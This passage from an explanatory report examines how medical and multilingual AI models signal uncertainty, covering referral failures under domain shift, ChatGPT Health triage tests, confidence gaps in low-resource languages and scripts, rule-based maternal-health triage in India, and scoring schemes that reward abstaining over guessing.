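| Medium | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| High | 40 | 2 | 10 |

The hospital can refer nothing, the low-confidence scans, or both the low- and medium-confidence scans. The error rate among the remaining scans is then:

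| Coverage | Home | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 23% |
| 70% | 9% | 20% |
| 40% | 5% | 25% |

At the original hospital, every extra referral lowers the error rate among the remaining diagnoses, but at the new hospital, referring 60 scans leaves a higher error rate than referring none. Picking the 60 at random would have done slightly better. Referring cases lowers the error rate among the rest only if the referred cases have a higher error rate than all the cases the model kept before the referral. The medium-confidence scans had an error rate of 13%, compared with an average of 20%, so referring them removed mostly correct diagnoses.

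A change of camera can push mistakes into the high-confidence group. As with the tissue scanners, suppose that a new camera adds a constant to the log-odds of disease, in this case 4. Three healthy eyes would be affected as follows:

| Healthy eye | Disease probability, old camera | Disease probability, new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy (log-odds −4) | 2% | 50% |
| Probably healthy (log-odds −2) | 12% | 88% |
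| Hard to call (log-odds −0.5) | 38% | 97% |

The model now refers the clearly healthy eye because its prediction of 50% is the most uncertain possible. It confidently diagnoses disease in the hardest eye without referring it.

In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested models trained to detect retinopathy on American images and found that, on Indian images, referring the least confident cases made performance on the remaining ones worse. For a standard network, AUROC (the chance that a diseased eye scores higher than a healthy one) fell from 0.94 with no referral to 0.91 after referring half of the images and 0.82 after referring 70%. On American images, referral had improved AUROC. Chest X-ray models failed in a similar way, and across the two tasks performance dropped by up to about 50% at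 high referral rates.

The cause was similar to that in the camera example. The models usually had low confidence when they missed disease in Indian eyes, so referral caught those cases. Many of their false alarms had high confidence, so the model's diagnosis stood. False alarms are less dangerous than missed disease, but they send healthy people to scarce specialists.

Accuracy suffered less than AUROC. Averaged over all referral rates, referral raised the standard network's accuracy on Indian images from 0.86 to 0.90, so a clinic would still have benefited somewhat. Accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 for a network trained with REMEDIS, the method that Azizi and colleagues designed to help medical models cope with new settings. Its training had included unlabelled Indian images, but Srivastava and colleagues found that this step taught the network to separate the two countries' images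 more sharply than it separated healthy eyes from diseased ones. Monte Carlo dropout did not prevent the failure either. Other combinations of training and referral methods typically improved results by more than 10%.

A hospital may not notice when a model fails to refer cases it gets wrong, because the hospital's experts see only the cases that the model flags as uncertain. To find the confident mistakes, someone has to check a sample of the cases that the model did not refer. One English evaluation of eye screening, described in Retinal Physician, planned for people to review a random 10% of the images that the software had cleared.

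### Rare conditions in intensive care

More recent models have the same weakness. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested a range of current models that identify patients' conditions from several kinds of intensive-care data. The models scored well on standard measures, but letting them defer uncertain predictions could substantially worsen their performance on the rest. They often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to incorrect ones, particularly for conditions with few training examples. Lopez and colleagues attribute the failure to these differences in calibration between conditions, so it could occur even when a model is not moved to a new hospital.

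When a hospital refers the cases a model is unsure about, the model's accuracy on the remaining patients can rise while its detection rate for a rare complication falls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the complication. The model gives 12 of them a probability of 55% and the other eight 3%. It also gives 55% to 30 patients without the complication. If the hospital refers everyone at 55%, accuracy rises from 96.2% on all 1,000 patients to 99.2% on the remaining 958. But the model misses all eight complications among those 958 patients, whereas it detected 60% of the complications in the full group.

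Despite that fall, the 12 referred patients are probably better off, since an expert is now looking at them. A fair test of deferral would count the combined mistakes of the model and the experts. The patients at risk are the other eight, because the model's confident "no" keeps them out of the expert's queue. A hospital could look for such cases by measuring calibration and missed diagnoses separately for each condition.

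Patients unlike those in the training data can also distort comparisons between hospitals. Azizmalayeri points out that intensive-care units use predicted outcomes to judge their own quality, so unreliable predictions for unfamiliar patients could make a unit look better or worse than it is.

### Which answers about a medical image can a clinic accept?

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, such as whether the heart is enlarged. *Adapt or Calibrate* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares nine ways of estimating confidence on five general-purpose vision-language models. The models answered three sets of medical questions: SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI), PATH-VQA (pathology images) and GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions from more than forty clinical tasks). On average, they answered 61% of the SLAKE questions correctly, 40% of PATH-VQA and 47% of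 GMAI-MMBench.

Two of the methods use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Three question the model again, for example by asking it to rate its answer from 0 to 100. The other four are probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probes were trained on questions about everyday photographs, not medical images.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked what share of answers a clinic could accept without review if it tolerated mistakes in at most 20% of those it accepted. They chose 20% as an illustration, not as a safe level for patients. For each method, they looked for a confidence cut-off that would keep mistakes within this limit on future questions with 95% certainty, and called the share of answers above it the certified coverage. The table gives SLAKE results for five methods, each with one cut-off shared by all five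 models. As before, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's words | 0.659 | – | 11.5% |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.646 | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Model's rating from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 30.1% | 0% |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.681 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
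| BICR (probe) | 0.695 | 20.3% | 6.0% |

InternalInspector had by far the best calibration and BICR the best ranking, but the clinic could accept more answers without review by using simple word probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC average over all answers, including the doubtful ones that a clinic would review anyway. A clinic that accepts the most confident answers without review needs to know how many of those are wrong.

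Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 answers are right. One method of scoring confidence gives 75% to 500 answers, of which 375 are right, and 45% to the rest, of which 225 are right. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.66. But a quarter of the answers in the higher-scoring group are wrong, so a clinic that allows at most 20% of accepted answers to be wrong cannot accept either group. Another method gives its highest score to 100 answers that are all right and the same lower score to the other 900. Its AUROC is 0.58, but the clinic can accept those 100 answers.

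A hospital that uses one good model can do better than the table suggests. On SLAKE, each of the three most accurate models could have about half its answers accepted (48% to 55%) if the cut-off was set for that model. Without local labels, though, the hospital would have to guess the cut-off. A cut-off of 80% confidence broke the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

Hospitals can also use local labels to retrain the probe. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, using half to retrain a probe and half to set the cut-off raised certified coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. Those figures are for new questions about images from the same collection. For questions about new images, a closer match to seeing new patients, coverage rose from zero to 30.6%. With only 500 labels, retraining could reduce coverage. One model's coverage was 48.7% when all the labels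 were used to set the cut-off, but 5.1% when half were used for retraining. With mistakes limited to 10%, no single cut-off for all five models passed on any of the three sets, and with a 5% limit nothing passed.

It is also unclear what the confidence scores depend on. The models lost 61% of their correct answers when the medical image was replaced with a blank one, so they could still get many questions right from the wording alone. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then looked at GMAI-MMBench answers that stayed the same when they swapped the medical image for unrelated photographs. None of the trained probes was less confident about these answers. High confidence may therefore sometimes reflect only the type of question, even though a clinician could reasonably assume that it reflects the patient's scan.

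### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

People who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to review doubtful answers, so the advice itself has to convey any doubt. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it with 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. They presented each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

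ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or a severe asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the physicians would have sent them to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost twelve times higher when a relative played down the symptoms, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The change was usually towards less urgent care. ChatGPT Health also directed patients to a suicide crisis line more often when they described no specific method than when they did, even though describing a specific method indicates higher risk.

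The triage chatbot's explanations sometimes included warnings that its recommendations left out. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

The 52% figure is based on very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply from Macquarie University in Australia, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced it to 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 came from only four vignettes in 16 versions each: two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, with and without test results. Other serious cases were excluded because their labels also accepted a less urgent answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the chatbot handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly, but the 52% figure does not include those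 responses.

Of the 33 failures, 28 were among the 32 answers about asthma and 5 were among the 32 about ketoacidosis, a rate of 16% for ketoacidosis. Whether the asthma answers were really failures depends largely on whether the patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, needed an emergency department at once. The clinician who audited the answers for the Macquarie team, and who is also an author of the reply, did not think so. Three physicians who worked from published guidelines disagreed.

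Fraile Navarro and colleagues also questioned the format. The original prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first. The team gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had the cases rewritten in a patient's words, with the same facts, and let the models answer in ordinary prose. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted each prose answer, including their own, to a letter.

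| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The judges had given a C, meaning a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, to every prose answer that counted as under-triage. These answers usually advised being seen the same day, which falls between C and D, and the judges had to pick one. Part of the 50% therefore arises because the scale has no option for same-day care.

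Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make them look less safe. In a separate test on another asthma case that the team wrote with help from language models, three of five models each chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. An earlier version of the reply concluded that natural conversation corrects models' triage failures, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the fuller experiment does not support this.

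The reply shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team had no access to it and tested general models instead. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in nearly every version, and the format was the same throughout. Mount Sinai notes that the test assessed the product at a single point in time and that such products change often.

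### Is a conditional answer a good warning?

Many of the prose answers gave conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told patients to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patients could not take them. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the 720 prose answers in the patient's-words test made more urgent care depend on further information. For the four emergencies, 34 of 48 answers (71%) did so.

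The ketoacidosis advice is in some ways better than a confidence score. A patient told "70% confident" would still have to work out what to do about the other 30%. The conditional answer identifies the missing meter reading, which a person with known diabetes can often take in minutes. It also advises patients without a meter to go to hospital. The reading has high value, in the sense that Reza and colleagues use for farming questions, because it would change the advice.

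Other conditions are weaker, such as one answer's instruction to go immediately if chest tightness returned within four hours. This requires someone who may be getting worse to wait and judge their own breathing, with no safe course if they misjudge it.

The conditional form is not a very informative signal of uncertainty. Conditions appear in 71% of emergency answers but also in about 59% of the others, so they are weak evidence that a case is dangerous. Habits of style also matter. On the same cases, Gemini 3 Flash asked the patient a question in 52% of answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17%. These counts also don't show whether conditional answers were wrong more often than plain ones, as they would need to be for the condition to serve as a useful warning. Telling patients to come back if they get worse is sensible, and doctors do it too, but adding that advice to every answer does not identify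 the doubtful ones.

Conditional advice also depends on the person who has to follow it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers described the symptoms. BMJ (2026) discusses a test in which only 43% of the chatbots' advice on what to do next was correct, and they tended to underestimate the urgency. Tools such as AI Consult in Kenya at least warn clinicians, who can examine the patient. Misunderstood conditional advice may be a greater danger for people writing in a language the model handles less well, such as some Indian languages.

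Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a multi-turn test in which researchers script the patient's replies in advance and score the model's final advice. This would show whether a model that asks for a glucose reading gives the right advice once it has the number. The scripts should also include patients who never reply, since these patients will act only on the model's first answer.

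## Does a model know when it is weaker in a language or script?

Language models tend to make more mistakes in languages with little training text. Their confidence often falls by less than their accuracy, which makes these mistakes more dangerous. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models the same questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

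### Three ways to read confidence

Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a multiple-choice question, one can rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to one. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities penalises languages that models split into more tokens, including many African languages. If each token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer gets 73% and a ten-token answer gets 35%. Averaging over the tokens avoids this, but the probabilities themselves may be too high. Grimbly cites evidence that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raises its confidence in many languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

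Verbalised confidence is how sure a model says it is in its reply, in numbers or words, such as "80% sure". In languages with little training text, a model may give no number at all, or give nearly the same number for every answer, which makes the number useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training that rewards honest confidence, which the next section explains, is meant to improve this signal.

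To measure self-consistency, one asks a model the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in its replies, and counts how many give the most common answer. This fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it reads "mushroom" as "mosquitoes", all ten replies can give the same answer about mosquitoes.

A developer can also tell the model to say when it is unsure. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with health questions in 15 languages and measured how often 13 models abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. All of them did worst in the group of languages with the least training text: Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% there, against 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, fell from 91% to 25%. A model that always said "unsure" would score well, so a high score is a good sign only if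 the model also answers the questions it knows.

### Sixteen African languages

In November 2026, Grimbly compared the three signals in English and 16 African languages. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice exam questions that professionals translated from English. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters got about half as many answers right in the African languages as in English. Their confidence was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones:

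| Signal | AUROC, English | AUROC, African languages | ECE, English | ECE, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Grimbly then measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. With self-consistency, three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples per question could not answer any questions without exceeding that error rate.

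Qwen2.5-32B was right on 82% of the English questions and 39% of the African-language ones. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 48 of every 100 African-language questions (the 39 it got right and about nine others) at its English error rate of 18%. With its actual ranking, it could answer seven. Across the seven models, lower accuracy alone would have reduced the share of questions they could answer at their English error rates from 100% to 51%, and poor ranking reduced it further to 7.6%.

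Recalibration did not help with this. Grimbly fitted a separate correction for each model and language on half the questions and tested it on the other half. ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions a model could answer stayed at 7.5%, because the correction did not change how the answers ranked by confidence. The figures are slightly optimistic, since Grimbly chose each cut-off after seeing which answers were right, and a clinic would have to choose one in advance.

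### Is the comparison with English fair?

When a model's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Wolof than in English, the confidence signal may be less reliable in Wolof, or the questions may be harder for the model in Wolof. Confidence also separates right from wrong answers less well on hard questions in English. Most studies compare the same questions in both languages, which can't separate the two explanations.

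Grimbly started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The AUROC gap of 0.22 almost disappeared, because English confidence scores are also unreliable on those questions. On the hardest tenth, English AUROC was 0.54, below the African average. Having fewer right answers does not explain the gap by itself, because the gap stayed the same when Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched.

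The alternative is to compare questions of similar difficulty. Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by how often other models got the English version wrong, then compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and weighting used. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every group, by about 50 points on the easiest questions. A question that is easy in English may be hard for the same model in Wolof, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

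The unadjusted gap is the relevant one for a clinic or farm service, whose users will ask their own questions in their own language. The adjusted figures matter more to developers, because if the questions are simply harder for the model, improving its grasp of the language should also improve its confidence.

Larger models have not closed the gap so far. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study (1.5 billion parameters) and the largest (32 billion), accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The AUROC gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion.

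### Commercial models

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested current services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. The study used 1,000 short digital-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and accepted an answer if its probability was at least 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave these answers probabilities of 98%, 52% and 30%, so only the English one was accepted.

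| Service | Coverage, English | Coverage, Swahili | Coverage, Javanese | Highest error rate among accepted answers, any language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.2% |

Confidence fell in the weaker languages here, which kept errors fairly low but sent many correct answers to a person. For gpt-6-luna, these made up 32% of all Swahili requests, against 22% in English. Its ECE was about the same in every language, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed this difference. The low error rates may depend on the task. When Yao and colleagues asked models whether one sentence followed from another, the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu.

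Confidence cut-offs gave less protection with the open models that Du and colleagues tested. A cut-off that kept accepted answers 95% accurate in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate about doubled. The mismatch was largest for judgements about harmful content in Swahili, where confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy. Accuracy losses also depended heavily on the base model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

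Du and colleagues also found that, in all 23 comparisons they made, test questions were easier when a language model translated them than when people did. A developer who uses a language model to translate an English test may therefore see a smaller gap between the languages than users will. Neither this study nor the one by Yao and colleagues tested the most capable chat models, so it remains unclear how well those models' confidence reflects their weakness in a language.

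### Hindi in Latin letters

Many people in India type their language in Latin letters instead of its own script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation. The senders used Latin letters in 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages. Models had to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or "insufficient information". The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B. The last two columns cover five Indian languages and Nepali.

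| | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergencies labelled emergencies | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Emergencies labelled "insufficient information" | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergencies labelled non-emergencies | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The models labelled non-emergencies "insufficient information" twice as often in Latin letters as in native script. These figures alone do not prove that spelling was the cause, since different people wrote the messages and the English rate was also high. But when GPT-4o converted the Latin-letter messages into native script, changing the spelling without adding any facts, its F1 score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Khullar and colleagues also translated 453 other health prompts into both scripts, and F1 was 5.4 points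 lower on average in Latin letters.

In one example, someone asked in Hindi written in Latin letters what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o called the message too vague to classify, but it classified a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency. A nurse who trusted the first label would ask the sender for unnecessary details.

The "insufficient information" label still reflected a real problem, because the models did read messages in Latin letters less well. All four models agreed on 57% of these messages, compared with 67% in native script and 68% in English. However, they were less likely to label an emergency a non-emergency when the message was in Latin letters (15.3% against 21.2%). When a model returns "insufficient information", it is therefore sensible to have it read the message again before asking the sender anything.

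Khullar and colleagues built a system that does this. It accepts the labels "emergency" and "non-emergency" as final. If the label is "insufficient information", the model converts the message into clean native script, reasons through it and chooses again. The results for messages in Latin letters were:

| Method | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies found | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies found |
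|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 75.9 | 64.3% | 70.5 | 63.9% |
| Convert every message | 77.7 | 51.7% | 77.1 | 65.3% |
| Convert only "insufficient information" | 82.5 | 69.3% | 76.4 | 71.5% |

GPT-4o needed to read only 24% of messages a second time, and Qwen3-80B only 16%. Converting every message made GPT-4o miss more emergencies, so it was better to convert only the messages the model was unsure about. Both models still missed about three emergencies in ten. The model never rereads an emergency that it first labels a non-emergency.

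### Does translating first help?

Yao and colleagues found that translating requests into English nearly removed the difference in coverage between languages for the commercial services. Among requests that a service understood in both languages, the English version passed the 90% cut-off 9 to 12 percentage points more often before translation and about one point more often after it. The services also did better on translations of requests that native speakers had written in five African languages than on the originals. With machine translation, gpt-6-luna's coverage rose from 60% to 78% and its accuracy from 84% to 89%.

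The gain was smaller in Grimbly's harder test, which used an older open translation model. Accuracy rose by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06, and the difficulty-matched gap shrank by about a quarter.

Translation can also make results worse. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, translating native-script messages into English lowered Qwen3-80B's F1 from 78.2 to 75.1. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot in India that searches medical guidelines before it answers. When the team translated users' questions before the search, an AI judge rated the answers slightly less correct and slightly worse at flagging emergencies. The chatbot now searches in the original language and translates only for later steps that need English.

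A mistranslation can also reach the deciding model as clear English, as in the farm-advice pilots in Kenya and Bihar, so this remedy needs a separate check on the translation.

### A cut-off for each language

Setting a separate cut-off for each language restores accuracy but reduces the number of answers. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy on accepted answers. They got 93.7% on new questions with 50 labelled questions in each language, and 94.9% with 500. But coverage was then only 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

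Yao and colleagues had the same difficulty. They fitted a cut-off to a 5% error rate in each language, but English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the other languages. About half of the cut-offs gave error rates above 5% on new requests, so fitting a cut-off does not guarantee the error rate.

A service with limited expert time may prefer to send experts a fixed share of cases. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small models pass their least confident answers to larger ones in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked answers from all four languages together, the share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 points. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. On difficult knowledge questions, however, low confidence was barely better than chance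 at identifying mistakes that the larger model could correct (an AUROC of 0.51). Quotas and cut-offs change how many cases are passed on, but they cannot improve a poor ranking within a language.

### Confidence from earlier layers

Better ranking requires new information, and some of it may already be inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, applied the model's output step W to the internal state h of every layer ℓ:

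$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad \text{confidence}_\ell = p_\ell(\hat{y})$$

Here ŷ is the answer that the last layer gives, so the method changes the confidence but keeps the answer. In English, the last layer was the best calibrated. In nearly all other languages, a layer shortly before it was better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these layers represent meaning in a way that many languages share, while the last layer specialises in English. Their method, LACE, uses labelled examples to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in each language, then averages the probabilities from those layers. The results on exam questions in 15 languages were:

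| Model | ECE, last layer | ECE, LACE | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.224 | 0.060 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.235 | 0.061 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| Aya | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.683 | 0.684 |

The two Llama models improved at ranking, which ordinary recalibration cannot achieve, as well as at calibration. Aya's ranking did not improve, and on a reading test it got worse. Zhou and colleagues did not measure coverage at a fixed error rate, so it is unclear how much LACE would raise a figure like Grimbly's 7.6%. LACE also needs labelled examples in each language and access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely give. Neither language's set of layers fully suits messages that mix Hindi and English.

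Using one temperature for all languages is simpler, but it made Llama 3's ECE slightly worse. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be overconfident in a weak language.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the better confidence signal depends on the task. When Llama 3 wrote free answers to factual questions in languages other than English, its verbalised confidence was less accurate than its average token probability (an ECE of 0.41 against 0.34). On mathematics problems, verbalised confidence was much more accurate (0.24 against 0.43). A developer therefore has to test both signals.

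Another approach uses several languages. Grimbly cites methods in which a model comments on its own answer in several languages before deciding whether to abstain, or compares its answers to the same question across languages. This may expose a mistake that ten samples in one language would repeat. It will not help if the model misreads the question before translating it, because every version will contain the same error.

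### Leaving the decision to written rules

A different remedy is to let the language model read the message and use fixed rules to decide what to do. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Noora Health, a charity whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. A language model translates each message into English and identifies which of 184 listed symptoms it mentions. Then 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether the message is an emergency. For example, the rules classify a baby moving less than usual as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

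The team compared this system with two others on 427 messages, of which 147 were emergencies:

| System | Emergencies found | Share of warnings that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 65.4% | 0.606 |
| Language model with the rules in its instructions | 83.7% | 58.6% | 0.689 |
| Language model finds symptoms, rules decide | 81.0% | 62.0% | 0.702 |

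Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down, since a language model that just read them did about as well. Separating the steps still helps, because staff can trace a mistake to the translation, the symptoms, the patient's details or a rule. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the system's release in June 2026 without retesting the language model. The system found 77% of emergencies in English, 82% in Hindi, 87% in Telugu and 73% in Punjabi, but with only 11 to 45 emergencies per language, these differences could be due to chance.

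The rules have no output for uncertainty. If the model finds no symptom from the list, the system returns "non-emergency", as it would for a harmless question. This happened when a woman wrote that her operation date had passed and she had completed nine months of pregnancy, because the list had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. A separate "no symptom recognised" label would let nurses look at such messages first.

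In use, the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The rate may be lower because the messages differ, but it may also be lower because busy nurses leave some wrong flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses' corrections can contain mistakes.

Before the MATRI chatbot answers, it checks the message for danger phrases and for similarity to 22 descriptions of emergencies. After its language model drafts an answer, another check can replace the draft with a fixed warning. Jha and colleagues tested MATRI with messages based on 150 patient profiles in each of three languages. In each language, 90 messages described cases that needed same-day or emergency care, including 45 immediate emergencies.

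| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, of 90 needing care | 82 (91.1%) | 80 (88.9%) | 77 (85.6%) |
| Immediate emergencies missed, of 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Immediate emergencies rated "same day", of 45 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The order of the languages is what one would expect from the amount of training text in each, but English and Assamese differ by only five messages. The second check, made after the model had drafted an answer, produced 160 of the 263 escalations, so the first check alone would have caught at most 103 of the 270 cases needing care. The fixed warnings sent at the last step were at first only in English, so even when the system recognised an emergency in an Assamese message, the sender might not have been able to read the reply.

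A system can also use rules to decide when to defer. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort notes about bone and joint problems in English, Hindi and Punjabi. Their system accepts a label only if the classifier's confidence is at least 60%, the note mentions symptoms that support the label, and the text is in the expected script. On 5,000 notes, it accepted 72.3% of the labels and was right on 84.4% of those, compared with 71.5% when it accepted everything. These figures imply that only about 38% of the deferred labels were right, so the rules filtered out many of the classifier's mistakes.

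The script rule suits hospital notes better than messages from patients. It treats Hindi in Latin letters as a risk, which is reasonable given the results on WhatsApp messages. But at the maternal-health organisation that Khullar and colleagues studied, the rule could send four out of five Hindi messages to a nurse.

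## How can a language model be trained to admit that it is unsure?

The rules and cut-offs in the previous section compensate for a language model's tendency to give definite answers even without good grounds. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain or to state its confidence honestly. How well this works depends largely on how they score its answers, because training makes a model do more of whatever scores well.

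Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

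Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and abstains on the other 40. A second model knows the same 60, guesses on the rest and gets four right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, although it gives 36 wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Training a model on more text does not remove its need to abstain. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" to those questions, but only if the scoring favours this over guessing.

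### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, the average score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Answering therefore pays only when q is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better, while an answer with a 90% chance scores +0.6. (The paper gives the penalty at this target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

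The same points can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many methods use a fixed penalty of 1. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this sets the cut-off at 50%, which is low for advice about medicines.

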